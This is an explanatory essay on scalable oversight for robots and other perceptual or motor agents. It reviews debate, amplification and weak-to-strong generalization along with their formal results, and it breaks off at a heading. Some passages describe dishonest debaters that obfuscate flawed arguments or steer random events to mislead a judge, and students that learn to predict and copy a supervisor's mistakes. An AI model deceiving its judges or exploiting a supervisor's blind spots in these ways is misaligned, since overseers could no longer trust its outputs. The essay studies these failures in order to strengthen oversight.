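# Debate and weak-to-strong supervision for AI agents whose skills are perceptual or motor

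## Two ways to supervise an agent that is better than its supervisor

Scalable oversight is AI safety research on how to supervise AI systems whose work a person could not reliably judge unaided. Most of it deals with systems that produce text, such as answers, arguments and computer code. It is less clear whether the same methods suit agents whose skill is seeing or moving, such as robots.

Some robots already outperform people at the tasks people train them on. *RL-100* (Lei, Li and colleagues, 2025) trained robot arms to fold boxes and towels, pour, unscrew nuts and bowl on a table top. The arms first imitated people who steered them by remote control. They then improved by trial and error while a person watched and pressed a key to reward each successful run, except in one task, pushing a block into place, which used a computed score instead. The trained robot succeeded in all 25 of its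 bowling attempts, while human players succeeded in 14 of theirs.

The person with the key had an easy job in that case, since anyone can see whether the pins have fallen. Suppose instead the scorer has to judge which of two grips on a wet glass is safer. A robot that has become better at this than the scorer will sometimes choose the safer grip when the scorer thinks it is the worse one. The scorer's judgement is the training signal, so training pushes the robot away from the safer grip in just those cases where the robot's choice is better than the scorer's.

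Even experts can have this problem. Ace, a table tennis robot, beat seven ranked professionals between February and April 2026, according to Sony AI's *What Happened After the Nature Paper* (2026). After watching one of Ace's shots, the former Olympic player Kinjiro Nakamura said he had never thought it possible, Nature Asia reports. Unlike kitchen work, table tennis has rules that decide who wins each point, so Ace's trainers did not need Nakamura to predict which shots would work.

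### How a judgement becomes a training signal

These agents are neural networks trained by gradient descent. The network takes an input, such as a camera image, and produces an output. The loss is a number that measures how far that output is from the supervisor's label. The training program computes the gradient of the loss, which gives the direction in which a small change to each weight would lower the loss. It then changes the weights accordingly and goes on to the next example. It doesn't check whether the label is correct, so it also trains the network to reproduce the supervisor's mistakes.

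Scoring every movement by hand would take far too long, so trainers often put a second network between the person and the agent. This reward model predicts which of two behaviours the person would prefer, and the agent trains to do well by its predictions. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, showed people pairs of clips, one to two seconds long, of simulated robots and Atari games, and asked which clip was better. If $R_1$ and $R_2$ are the total rewards that the model assigns to the two clips, its predicted probability that the person prefers the first is

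$$P(1 \succ 2) = \frac{e^{R_1}}{e^{R_1} + e^{R_2}}$$

and training adjusts the rewards until these probabilities fit the answers people gave. About an hour of such feedback was enough to teach a simulated robot a backflip. The method makes some allowance for careless raters, because it assumes a 10 per cent chance that any given answer is random. That does not help with a rater who consistently prefers the worse clip. The reward model will learn that preference along with all the others.

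### Improving the signal

A person who cannot do a backflip can still recognise one. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) addresses the harder case, in which a person can neither do the task nor tell whether an agent has done it well. It proposes a game in which two AI agents see the same question, each give an answer, and then take turns making short statements. A judge, who may be a human or a weaker model, picks the winner. The game is zero-sum, so each agent gains by exposing the other's mistakes. In the paper's example, the question is where to go on holiday. One agent proposes Alaska and the other Bali. The first objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge only has to be able to weigh the last point made, and need not have thought of passports beforehand.

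Debate depends on it being harder to lie than to refute a lie. Irving and colleagues support that claim with an analogy from complexity theory, but they consider it an empirical question whether it holds in any particular setting.

Researchers test whether the opposing agent makes a difference by comparing debate with consultancy, in which one AI system argues to the judge unopposed. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) assigns the consultant an answer, which may be right or wrong, and does not let it concede. The judge may question the consultant.

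Recent evidence favours debate when the judges are human. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) asked people about little-known developments in science and technology before and after they read a debate between two copies of a strong language model. Accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent. With a consultant instead of a debate, it went from 51.3 to 48.8 per cent, which is no real change. Weaker AI models benefited less reliably as judges. In one set of trials, GPT-5.2 improved from about 85 to 90 per cent, while Claude Sonnet 4 dropped from about 85 to 79 per cent, just short of statistical significance.

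*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) offers a possible reason for the uneven results. It used programming problems and abstract grid puzzles to compare a consultant defending its own solution with a debate in which a critic could agree or disagree with that solution. Debate gave more accurate verdicts in three of five pairings of debater and judge. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two, the critic had no such advantage, and the judge tended to summarise its objections without testing them. Five pairings is a small sample, as Elasky and colleagues acknowledge, but it makes sense that debate would help when the critic is better than the judge at spotting errors and the judge can check its claims. A critic of a computer program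 can give the judge an input on which the program fails, and a critic of a robot's grip would need evidence that is equally easy to check.

Amplification also helps the supervisor, but without an opponent. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) describes a person who splits a question too large to answer alone into sub-questions, gives these to copies of the current AI agent, and combines the replies. The agent then trains to give the combined answer directly. This makes it a slightly better assistant, so in the next round the person and the assistants together can answer a slightly harder question. The experiments covered five toy problems, such as finding the distance between two points in a network, and used a hand-written program instead of a person to split the questions. The method needs tasks that can be split into parts that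 someone can answer separately and then combine.

### Generalising past the signal

Weak-to-strong supervision does not correct the supervisor's bad labels. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov et al., 2023) proposed studying it with two models, the smaller one standing in for the human. The small model, called the weak supervisor, labels examples and makes mistakes. A larger pretrained model, called the strong student, trains on those labels. Weak-to-strong generalization occurs if the student then scores higher than its supervisor against the true answers. For comparison, the experimenters also train the large model on correct labels and call its resulting performance the strong ceiling.

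They summarise the result as the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{weak}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{weak}}$$

Suppose a weak supervisor recognises 60 per cent of objects correctly, a large student model trained on its labels recognises 70 per cent, and the same large model recognises 80 per cent when trained on correct labels instead. The PGR is (70 − 60) / (80 − 60), or 0.5. A PGR of 0 means that the student did no better than its supervisor, and 1 means that it did as well as it would have with correct labels. Because the PGR is a ratio, scores of 60, 61 and 62 per cent also give 0.5, although the student gained only one point. Measuring the ceiling requires correct labels, so experimenters can compute the PGR on tasks whose answers they know, but not on tasks that are too hard for a human supervisor.

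Burns and colleagues reason that a student can beat the labels it learned from because a large pretrained model already represents much of what the task requires, so the labels only have to bring out an existing ability. A blog post also titled *Weak-To-Strong Generalization* (2025) compares this to learning from a textbook full of typos. A student who considers only grammatical sentences cannot reproduce the typos, and so learns roughly what the corrected book would have taught. The same post describes the method as amplification without the amplifying step. It adds that a strong enough student with enough data will be able to predict the typos too, and will then copy its teacher's errors.

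### What separates the two approaches

Debate and amplification try to improve the supervisor's signal, whereas weak-to-strong supervision uses a poor signal and relies on the student to generalise beyond it. In a debate about the wet glass, one model would point out the water under the robot's thumb, and the scorer, if convinced, would change the label. Under weak-to-strong supervision the label would stay wrong. The hope is that a student that has already learned a good deal about grips would learn the idea of a firm hold, which fits most of the scorer's labels, instead of learning the scorer's mistakes.

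Debate fails if the judge believes the worse argument, or if the better agent cannot put its case in a form the judge can check. Weak-to-strong supervision fails if the student learns the supervisor's errors. This can go unnoticed, because the supervisor will see nothing wrong when the student repeats them.

In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), Google DeepMind favours debate. Its researchers think they have a better chance of improving the signal, where theory offers some guidance, than of understanding and controlling how a student generalises. But Burns and colleagues call the two approaches complementary, and a trainer could use both. Debate could correct some of the labels, and the student could generalise past the errors that remain. Neither approach has much of a track record outside research. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*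 (2026) reports that, as of October 2026, no leading AI laboratory had been documented using scalable oversight protocols in production.

### Perceptual and motor skill

A perceptual skill extracts information from the senses or sensors, as when a radiologist spots a tumour. A motor skill produces the right movement, as in catching a ball. Most useful robots need both. Such skills are hard to supervise because there may be no verbal reasons behind them. People who catch balls well usually cannot explain how they do it, and a network that has learned to grip from thousands of attempts may be unable to explain its behaviour either. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a Google DeepMind paper, allows for behaviour whose justification is "non-verbalisable" because it comes from statistical patterns in a large dataset or from concepts with no short description in words. The paper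 calls for oversight methods that take such reasons into account, but the passage does not explain how to do this.

Movement is also continuous, which makes it hard to supervise with debates that each address one question. Irving and colleagues concluded in 2018 that an agent operating a robot would need one debate per action, because it can compute each action only after taking the one before. The RL-100 robot took 832 control steps, or about 41 seconds, to fold a box. It issued its movements in groups, which reduces the number of separate decisions, but training also took about a thousand practice runs per task on average. No human could judge that many debates. Irving and colleagues proposed having a trained model predict the judge's verdict in most of them, and holding no debates after training.

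On the other hand, the results of a movement are often easy to see even when its causes are not, which can make supervision easier than it is for a long legal contract. A person who could never match the bowling robot can still count pins. Where only the outcome matters and anyone can see whether it is good, the supervisor is not weak in the relevant sense and needs neither debate nor weak-to-strong generalization. But two runs can reach the same goal with very different quality, and *Eval-Actions* (2026) points out that a label of success or failure cannot separate them. Lei and colleagues partly addressed this by automatically subtracting reward for slow or jerky movement. They had no such formula for telling a secure grip from a lucky one, and a supervisor who sees only that the glass did not fall cannot tell which it was.

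These questions matter more because the most capable AI systems may not keep working in language. Some critics of language models expect their successors to still learn by gradient descent but to work on something other than words, for instance as world models, which predict how a scene will change. Methods that need words might not carry over to such systems. Weak-to-strong supervision requires only labels and a network that can train on them, so the procedure would still apply, though the student might not generalise well. Debate is less likely to carry over. It doesn't restrict how the agents work inside, and a statement can be something other than a sentence, such as a countermove in the board game Go. But the judge has to be able to assess the statements, and Irving and colleagues ultimately aimed for debate in natural language. Burns and colleagues also built their experiments around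 pretrained language models, and planned to revise the setup if pretraining such models stopped being the dominant way to build AI.

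## Formal arguments: what debate and amplification require of the judge

The mathematical case for debate concerns how much a weak judge can decide with the help of two strong, opposing debaters. Their statements don't have to be in words and may be numbers, pixels or moves on a board. For a robot, the question is therefore whether a judge could check statements about its movements, whatever form they take.

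### The debate game

The two debaters may give the same answer to the question $q$. They take turns up to a fixed limit, and the judge follows an instruction, such as to reward the debater who said the most useful true thing.

Irving and colleagues hope that, if lying is harder than refuting a lie, both agents will do best by telling the truth as convincingly as they can. More exactly, they hope this holds in every Nash equilibrium, meaning every pair of strategies where neither agent can gain by changing only its own. They also hope that training the agents against each other will lead to such an equilibrium.

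The debates can be short because each one follows a single path down the tree of possible claims, objections and replies. To win, an agent needs to find a flaw in only one of its opponent's claims. An agent that switches arguments loses, so the agent that proposed Alaska for the holiday could not change its answer to Hawaii halfway through. If both agents choose their statements well, the path they follow is evidence about the whole tree.

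### From P to PSPACE

Irving and colleagues estimate how much debate could add to a judge's powers by replacing the human with a program $H$ that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. The problems such a program can solve alone form the class P. If an agent proposes a solution and $H$ only has to check it, $H$ can handle the larger class NP, which contains problems whose solutions are easy to check but may be hard to find. The backflip is like an NP problem, because the person giving feedback could recognise a good one without being able to do it.

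Debate adds an opponent. With one statement each, the first agent can win if

$$\exists x\, \forall y\; H(q, x, y) = 1$$

or in words, if there is a statement $x$ that the judge will still accept after any reply $y$. Every further turn adds another "there is" or "for all" to the formula. If the number of turns may grow polynomially with the length of the question, debate reaches PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.

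In a debate, a judge can settle a question it could never work out itself, such as how many primes there are below one million. The first agent states the total and the count for each half of the range, and the judge checks that the two counts add up to the total. If the total is wrong, at least one of those counts is wrong too, and the opponent names that half. The first agent splits that half in the same way, and after about 20 rounds a single number remains. The judge then only has to test whether that number is prime.

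The theorem assumes that the agents have unlimited computing power and play perfectly, and that the judge makes no mistakes, so Irving and colleagues treat it as an analogy. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) finds that, under similar assumptions, the judge needs to read very little. It uses a method called cross-examination, in which one debater writes out every step of a computation and the other either accepts it or points to one faulty step. For a computation of $m$ elementary steps, the judge reads at most $\log_2 m + 3$ bits, which give the location of the alleged error, the disputed result and its two inputs. For a million steps, that is 23 bits.

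### Go as a debate

A game of Go can serve as a debate conducted in moves instead of words. A novice cannot judge a move by AlphaZero, a program that plays better than any human. But a second copy of AlphaZero can answer the move, the first copy can reply, and so on until the game ends and the novice can count the score. If the first copy wins, that is good evidence, though not proof, that its move was right, because an equally strong opponent would probably have exploited a mistake.

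As Irving and colleagues point out, an amateur can easily see who won a game of Go but will struggle to say which moves were mistakes, even after watching the whole game. The method still works because the rules fix what the board looks like after each move and every game ends in a score that anyone can count.

Gripping a wet glass has no rules like those of Go. Extrapolating from Go, one could imagine an opponent that nudges the glass and a robot that shifts a finger in response, with the exchange continuing until the robot either shelves the glass or drops it. This would require many glasses or a simulator that the judge had reason to trust.

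### Amplification as an algorithm

Amplification has no opponent, so the person has to supply the structure that the opponent's objections would otherwise provide. In the version that Christiano and colleagues tested, four processes run at the same time:

1. A person, $H$, answers questions with the help of sub-questions put to the current agent, $X$, and the computer records each choice.
2. A second network, $H'$, trains to predict the person's choices.
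3. $H'$ takes over the person's role and answers many more questions with help from $X$.
4. $X$ trains to give those final answers directly.

At first $X$ answers at random, and the person correctly answers only the questions they can answer alone. $X$ learns to answer these first.

Instead of prose, the experiments used strings of two to eight symbols from a vocabulary of 10 to 30. In one of the five tasks, $X$ receives a rule that moves each of 64 items to a new position and must say where an item ends up after many applications of the rule. To find the position after 12 moves, the program that replaced the person asks for the position after 6, and then asks where that position leads after 6 more. Each item is a pair of letters from an alphabet of eight, so a string of four letters can state that one item moves to another's place.

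Amplification learned all five tasks almost as fast as ordinary training on correct answers. The program that stood in for the person had to answer between 6,000 and 24,000 queries per task, whereas ordinary training needed tens of millions of correct labels. These results show that amplification can work without natural language, at least where someone already knows an exact way to divide the problem. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that the experiments do not show whether people can divide up realistic tasks.

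A robot trained by amplification would not have to ask itself sub-questions, because training discards the decomposition and leaves the agent free to learn a shortcut that treats the problem as a whole. The hard part is finding a decomposition to train on. In the experiments, the decomposition ended in primitive questions, such as where the rule sends one item, and the program immediately received the correct answers. For a grip, the primitive questions would presumably be about measurements, and somebody would have to know which measurements make a grip secure. Christiano and colleagues had other problems in mind. They list driving well among the tasks that people can judge for themselves, and give designing a transit system as an example of a task "beyond human scale".

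Irving and colleagues expect debate and amplification to be about equally powerful in theory, since PSPACE can be defined through adversarial games or repeated subdivision. But debate has an advantage when there are many options. If a judge can compare any two grips, two statements are enough to find the best of a thousand, because the second agent wins if it can name a better grip than the first agent did. Amplification would need about ten levels of pairwise comparisons.

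### What the judge has to be able to check

*(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (Kovařík and Carey, 2019) defines debate so that the agents may argue in any set of symbols, including binary code. In the simplest version of its model, the world is a list of features, and each statement reveals the value of one of them. The judge can verify one feature per debate, which is enough to deter lies about any of them. If the answer depends on no more features than there are rounds, the honest agent wins because it can reveal every relevant feature by itself. This model came from the 2018 experiment in which agents revealed single pixels of a handwritten digit.

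This judge can take in only a few features, but it knows how likely every possible state of the world is and updates its beliefs perfectly with each new feature. A person looking at force readings from a robot's fingertips, by contrast, may have all the relevant features and still not know whether the grip is firm. So the statements do not have to be in words, but the judge has to know what they imply. In Go, the judge can work that out from the scoring rules.

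The evidence also has to be genuine. In an example from Irving and colleagues, two agents cannot usefully debate whether a coin landed heads if nobody ever reveals the coin. This requirement does not depend on language, so video or sensor recordings could meet it if the agents could not tamper with them. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) explicitly allows for such evidence through an "oracle", a source of answers that the debaters and the judge can consult. The oracle mainly represents human judgement, but it can also include observations from a camera or other sensor.

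When a robot chooses between two ways of gripping a glass, nobody finds out what would have happened with the grip it didn't use. The trainers could estimate the result by trying that grip on a similar glass or in a simulator. If they do neither, debaters who disagree about the unused grip are arguing about an event that never took place.

### One debate per action

The 2018 proposal needs debates only during training, which makes their speed less of an obstacle. But in doubly-efficient debate, a later version, Brown-Cohen and colleagues keep the two models debating after training, without a human, and trust the first model's output only if the second does not point out a flaw. A robot under that scheme would have to either wait for its opponent or act before the check was complete.

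A single action is harder to judge because, like a move in Go, its quality depends on what happens next, and for a robot, working that out requires predicting the physics. Irving and colleagues describe a way to debate a simulation, much like the one for counting primes. One agent states what the simulated world looks like at the halfway point and at the end, the opponent says which half contains an error, and they repeat this within that half until they disagree about a single step. Ten halvings would be enough for the 832 control steps that the RL-100 robot took to fold a box.

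The method works only if the simulation is deterministic. If it involves chance, a dishonest agent can choose random events that make each step look plausible even though the outcome as a whole is very improbable. It could show a wet glass staying in a bad grip because every droplet happened to run the right way. The agents could make the simulation deterministic again by fixing the random numbers in advance, but Irving and colleagues doubt that realistic agents could learn to predict a chaotic system so exactly.

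The 2023 protocol of Brown-Cohen and colleagues prevents either debater from choosing how random events turn out. At each step, one debater states the probability of an event. Both debaters then supply a random number between 0 and 1, and the fractional part of the sum determines whether the event happens. The result is random as long as at least one of the numbers is truly random. If the opponent thinks a stated probability is wrong, it stops the debate, and the judge checks that step by sampling it repeatedly.

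The protocol also requires small errors to stay small. If the probability of each uncertain answer shifts by at most $\delta$, the probability of the final outcome must shift by at most $K\delta$ for some constant $K$. The number of samples the judge needs then depends on $K$ but not on the length of the computation. But even with $K = 1$, the protocol's constants require about 20 million samples of the disputed step. Constants in proofs are often much larger than practice would require, but the judge would still have to repeat the same moment many times. This is possible in a simulator but not with a real glass, because the droplets on it never lie in exactly the same place twice.

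### Obfuscated arguments

An honest debater may know that its opponent's argument is wrong without being able to say where. Barnes and Christiano ran into this problem in 2020 while testing debate with human debaters and judges. Their *Debate update* illustrates it with RSA-2048, a very large number used as a challenge in cryptography. A fast test shows that the number is not prime but does not reveal its factors. A dishonest debater claims that it has no prime factor below some value $X$ and none above it. The honest debater knows that one of these claims is false, but could only tell which by narrowing down the factors, which is too hard. As the debate continues into smaller and smaller ranges, nearly every claim the judge looks at is true.

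The honest debater can say only that each step has a small chance of being wrong. A dishonest debater can say the same about a correct proof, so the judge has trouble telling a flawed proof from a correct one. Barnes and Christiano do not think this example would defeat debate, because the judge might notice that one argument relies on a much harder problem than the other. But they constructed similar arguments without this giveaway for all the physics questions they studied.

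Debaters could avoid the problem by writing out their arguments in full. In doubly-efficient debate, one debater writes out the entire chain of reasoning in steps that a human could check, the other points to a faulty step, and the human judges only that step. The honest side then needs only polynomial computation, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. However, *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that an AI may reach an answer in a few steps of its own even when an argument that humans could judge would be too long to produce. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call the need for a written chain of reasoning a key limitation of their results. This requirement would rule out most motor skills if AIs, like people, mostly can't put the reasoning behind them into words.

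Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, instead make the honest opponent's job easier by no longer requiring it to find the flaw. One agent, the prover, answers the question and splits its argument into a few subclaims. The other, the estimator, states how likely each subclaim is to be true. The prover picks a subclaim whose estimate it thinks is wrong, says whether the estimate is too high or too low, and splits that subclaim in turn. In the last round, a human judges a claim small enough to check. If the prover named the direction correctly, it scores in proportion to the estimator's error. The prover can also score in earlier rounds, when the estimator's new probabilities do not fit its previous ones.

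Suppose that one of five subclaims is false and neither agent can tell which. The estimator gives each a 20 per cent chance of being false. Whichever one the prover picks is probably true, so the estimate is off by only 20 percentage points, and by about 4 if the prover hides a flaw the same way in the next round. The prover therefore gains little by hiding the flaw. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an estimator can always limit the prover's gain in this way with a bounded amount of extra computation. But the bound grows very quickly with the number of subclaims, so each claim can have only a few.

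An estimator could misuse the same tactic against an honest prover, by slightly doubting every part of a correct argument until the whole looks improbable. To prevent this, Brown-Cohen and colleagues require the argument to be stable. Let $z$ be the correct answers to the subclaims and $M(z)$ the conclusion that follows from them. Now replace $z$ with random answers $z'$, each of which has a probability of at most $\varepsilon$ of being wrong. The argument is $\rho$-stable if, for every $\varepsilon$ and every such set of random answers,

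$$P[M(z') \neq M(z)] \le \rho\,\varepsilon$$

They give the example of a drug that two-thirds of studies find effective. Overturning that majority would require a quarter of the favourable studies to be wrong. If a random quarter are wrong, each favourable study has a 25 per cent probability of being wrong, but the majority is certain to flip, so $\rho$ is 4. The errors in this example all occur together, and the definition has to cover such cases. An earlier version of the paper defined stability differently, which led to an error in its main theorem. Three researchers found and fixed the error and became co-authors of a revised version dated July 2026.

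Stability affects only how useful the protocol is. An honest estimator can defeat a false argument even if the argument is unstable, but it may also defeat an unstable argument that is true.

### Whether perceptual judgements are stable

Brown-Cohen and colleagues expect stability where many uncertain pieces of evidence add up, as in science or law. They hope that a proof-checking program could instead handle mathematical proofs, where one wrong line can invalidate the whole proof. Whether perception and movement are stable must be inferred from the definition.

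Recognising an object by many independent cues resembles the drug example. If a share $p$ of equally important cues supports the right answer and the majority decides, then $\rho = p/(p - \tfrac{1}{2})$. This is 2.25 when 90 per cent of the cues support the right answer and 11 when 55 per cent do. Obvious cases are therefore stable, but a supervisor mostly needs help with close ones, which are not.

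Many physical judgements are not decided by majority. For example, a grip may be safe only if several conditions all hold. Water under the thumb is enough to show that the grip is unsafe, so $\rho$ is 1. To show that the grip is safe, the prover has to establish every condition, so $\rho$ equals the number of conditions. Debate would then be better at exposing a fault than at showing that there is none.

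Long movements make this worse if every step has to go right. An argument about 832 steps, halved ten times, has a $\rho$ of 2 at each level. The theory then suggests that training would need on the order of $2^{10}$, or about a thousand, debates to produce a useful signal, which is no better than checking each step. The problem is smaller if the robot can recover from its mistakes. A robot can't correct a bowling ball after releasing it, but a robot folding a towel can pinch the cloth again after a bad start, so a wrong answer about one pinch need not change the verdict on the fold.

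Debate may be unnecessary when an answer would still hold if a small fraction of the judgements behind it were wrong. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, object that debate depends on two equally able models, one of which tells the truth. They show that a single model can prove an error-tolerant answer to a much weaker verifier, which only has to spot-check some of the judgements. If the answer could survive errors in 5 per cent of them, the most efficient version needs on the order of 20 checks. Spot checks are not enough if the answer depends on every judgement being right.

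Chen and colleagues suggest making tasks more robust by asking several people and taking the majority answer. For a robot, extra cameras or repeated trials might serve the same purpose. These measures help with occasional mistakes, but if all the scorers prefer the worse grip for the same reason, so will the majority. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave systematic human error as a problem for future protocols.

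These methods all assume that a judgement has parts to check, but a skilled judgement may have none that a person would recognise. Barnes and Christiano distinguish between knowing something through step-by-step reasoning, which is debate's focus, and knowing it by generalising from data, as in pattern recognition. They observe that experts are often justified in being 90 per cent sure of an answer even when they could not write out an argument that a layperson could verify, because their confidence comes from experience. Knowing how to catch a ball seems to be knowledge of this kind.

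Prover-estimator debate would probably reject a good grip if the robot had no stable argument for it. Training would favour grips the robot could defend over better ones it could not. Irving and colleagues consider this acceptable in some cases, since an answer that nobody can explain may also be less trustworthy. When no checkable argument can justify a decision, Barnes and Christiano see little alternative to trusting what the model has learned from its data, which would require a better understanding of how models generalise.

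## Formal arguments: when a student can outperform its teacher's labels

A supervisor who cannot follow an argument about a skill can still label examples of it. Some of the labels will be wrong, and training also fits the student to those. But the student can repeat the supervisor's mistakes on new examples only if it can predict where the supervisor would make them.

### Random and predictable errors

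Suppose a scorer looks at photographs of 100 safe grips and labels 20 of them unsafe. If these errors are random, nothing in the photographs distinguishes the 20 from the rest. Unless the student memorises individual photographs, it can do no better than to give every grip an 80 per cent chance of being labelled safe. If it must choose one label per grip, it chooses "safe" and is right all 100 times.

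Now suppose the 20 are exactly the grips that hold the glass from below, because the scorer wrongly marks such grips as bad. A student that can recognise them can predict every label. Cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification, is the average of $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability that the student gave to the label. It is 0.50 for a student that always gives the correct answer a probability of 80 per cent, and 0 for one that has fully learned the scorer's error. Training therefore favours the second student, which is right about only 80 grips.

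The same goes for movements. If the right force is 10 newtons and the labels are 8, 9, 11 and 12, a student that minimises squared error learns the average, which is 10. If the scorer's labels are always 2 newtons too high, the student learns 12, however many labels it gets. Averaging movements also fails if half the demonstrations pass a vase on the left and half on the right, because the average path goes through the vase.

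*Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) proves that random errors can cancel out when an expert chooses from a fixed list of options. The expert in the proof usually picks the best option and otherwise picks at random. A model that imitates this expert perfectly makes mistakes just as often. To beat the expert, the model has to pick its most probable option more often than the expert did. Lowering a setting called the temperature makes it do this. The proof also covers groups of experts who are each good in different situations and guess in the others. In a test, a model trained on chess games between players rated up to 1000 reached a rating of about 1500.

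### Disagreement and improvement

Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, tie a student's improvement to its disagreement with its teacher. Their term for the average squared difference between the student's predictions and the teacher's labels is the misfit. If $E_{\text{teacher}}$ and $E_{\text{student}}$ are the average squared errors of the two against the right answers, then under certain assumptions

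$$E_{\text{student}} \le E_{\text{teacher}} - \text{misfit}$$

so the student improves by at least the misfit. A student that reproduces the labels perfectly has a misfit of 0 and gains nothing.

For example, suppose the scorer's labels for grip force contain two unrelated kinds of error. Errors that depend on the weight of the glass contribute 1 to the average squared error, and errors that depend on how tired the scorer is contribute 4, for a total of 5. The robot can sense the weight but not the scorer's tiredness, so it copies the weight errors and drops the others. Its own error is then 1 and the misfit is 4. If the weight errors had contributed 4 and the tiredness errors 1, the labels would have been equally accurate, but the robot's error would have been only 1 lower than theirs.

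The proof uses Pythagoras's theorem. It represents each possible set of predictions as a point, with squared error as squared distance. Training moves the student to the point nearest the teacher among those it can reach. If the right answer is also within reach, the lines from the student to the teacher and to the right answer meet at an angle of at least 90 degrees. The squared distance from the teacher to the right answer is therefore at least the sum of the other two squared distances.

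This argument requires the set of functions the student can learn to be convex, meaning that any weighted average of two functions in the set is also in the set. This holds if training changes only the last linear layer of a network and leaves its representation of the input fixed, but it generally fails if training changes the whole network. The theorem also assumes squared error, unlimited data and a student that can represent the right answer exactly. Charikar and colleagues relax the last two assumptions in a second theorem, which adds error terms that shrink as the student's representation improves and the number of labels grows. When they trained models to predict properties of molecules, such as solubility, the gain closely matched the misfit.

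Unlike measuring the PGR, measuring the misfit doesn't require correct labels. But a student may also disagree with its teacher because the student is wrong. When Charikar and colleagues pretrained their networks on much less data, for example, the larger network learned a worse representation than the smaller one, and its misfit showed roughly how much accuracy it had lost.

Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, prove that unlabelled data cannot show whether a student does better or worse than its supervisor. They describe two possible worlds in which the inputs, the labels from two supervisors and the trained students are all the same. The first supervisor's student does better than that supervisor in one world and worse in the other. A small number of correct labels can show which is the case, and the number needed to choose among supervisors does not depend on the size of the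 student's representation. A robot's trainers could get some correct labels by pulling on a few of the glasses to see which grips hold.

### How representations decide which errors survive

Xue, Li and Mirzasoleiman (2025), in *Representations Shape Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, work out which of the teacher's errors the student will copy. They compare the student with the same model trained on correct labels, and find that the average squared difference between the two is approximately

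$$\left\| P_s\,(I - P_w)\,\frac{y}{\sqrt{n}} \right\|^2$$

Here $y$ lists the right answers to $n$ examples. The matrix $P_w$ keeps the part of $y$ that the weak teacher can express with its main features, so $I - P_w$ keeps the part the teacher misses. $P_s$ then keeps the portion of that missing part that the student can express. The student thus falls short on what it could have learned but its teacher could not.

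A robot with better senses than its supervisor may not benefit from them when it is trained on the supervisor's labels. Suppose the firmness of a grip is the sum of two independent factors, finger position and dryness, each with a variance of 1, and the supervisor can see only position. The supervisor's ratings ignore dryness, so they have an average squared error of 1. A robot that represents position and dryness as separate features can match these ratings exactly by ignoring dryness too. Its touch sensors are then of no use, because it has learned from the labels that dryness is irrelevant.

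A robot whose one prominent feature is firmness does better. It cannot use position without also using dryness, so the closest it can get to the scorer's ratings is half the true firmness. This cuts its average squared error to 0.5. If it only has to choose the firmer of two grips, it is always right, because halving every rating leaves their order unchanged. A representation helps when the wanted concept stands out more in it than the cues the supervisor relies on.

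Xue and colleagues give a similar example in which the teacher's error is 0.4 and the student's is 0.16, although the student reproduces its training labels almost perfectly. The student memorises the noise in the labels using many random features that have almost no effect on its predictions for new examples. The researchers also tested the theory on 150 small networks that predict properties of molecules and on 52 language models. The student's error correlated strongly with the overlap between what the teacher missed and what the student could express, even when training changed the entire language model.

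Other work finds large gains under narrow conditions. Oliveira and Paquette (2026), in *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory*, study two-layer networks in which only the output layer learns. For one simple type of target, the student's error is proportional to the square of the teacher's, so reducing the teacher's error to a tenth would reduce the student's to about a hundredth. They also identify conditions under which the student does not improve at all. Li and Cai give an example with two cases. The supervisors' average squared error is 5 in both, but the student's error is 3 in one and 6 in the other. The student can do worse than its supervisors because it cannot represent all of the right answer.

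*On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) describes a more hopeful case, in which the teacher knows an easy, task-specific skill and the student already has a harder, more general one from pretraining. The student learns the easy skill from imperfect labels and keeps the hard one, unless it trains on those labels for so long that it forgets the hard skill. Similarly, a scorer might teach a robot that glasses belong on the shelf, while the robot relies on what it already knows about friction.

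### Too much training on weak labels

More labels help average out the teacher's random errors, but they also give the student more chances to learn the predictable ones. Burns and colleagues expect the PGR to fall to 0 with unlimited data and ordinary training. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025) reports this pattern in language models, where a larger student beat its smaller teacher only when data was limited and eventually matched it as the data grew.

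Stopping training early can help. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (Oh, Song and Yun, 2025) analyses image-style networks that classify inputs containing easy signals, hard signals and noise. When data is plentiful, the student corrects its teacher's labels early in training and can lose some of that accuracy later. Burns and colleagues saw a similar decline on language tasks, in some cases before the student had gone through the data once. Stopping at the best moment raised the PGR by 15 percentage points compared with training to the end, but they needed correct labels to find that moment. Stopping according to the weak labels gained only about 5 points.

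Theorists sometimes call a model that has learned to predict its supervisor's answers, rather than the correct ones, a "human simulator". Burns and colleagues looked for such imitation by counting how often student and supervisor gave the same answer. With ordinary training, the two in many cases agreed more often than the supervisor was right, so the student must have copied some mistakes. Larger students copied fewer. This is encouraging, but the supervisors were small language models and the students had learned from text written by people, so the students had little practice at predicting their supervisors' mistakes. A future model trained on human data may be much better at predicting the mistakes of human supervisors.

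### The confidence loss

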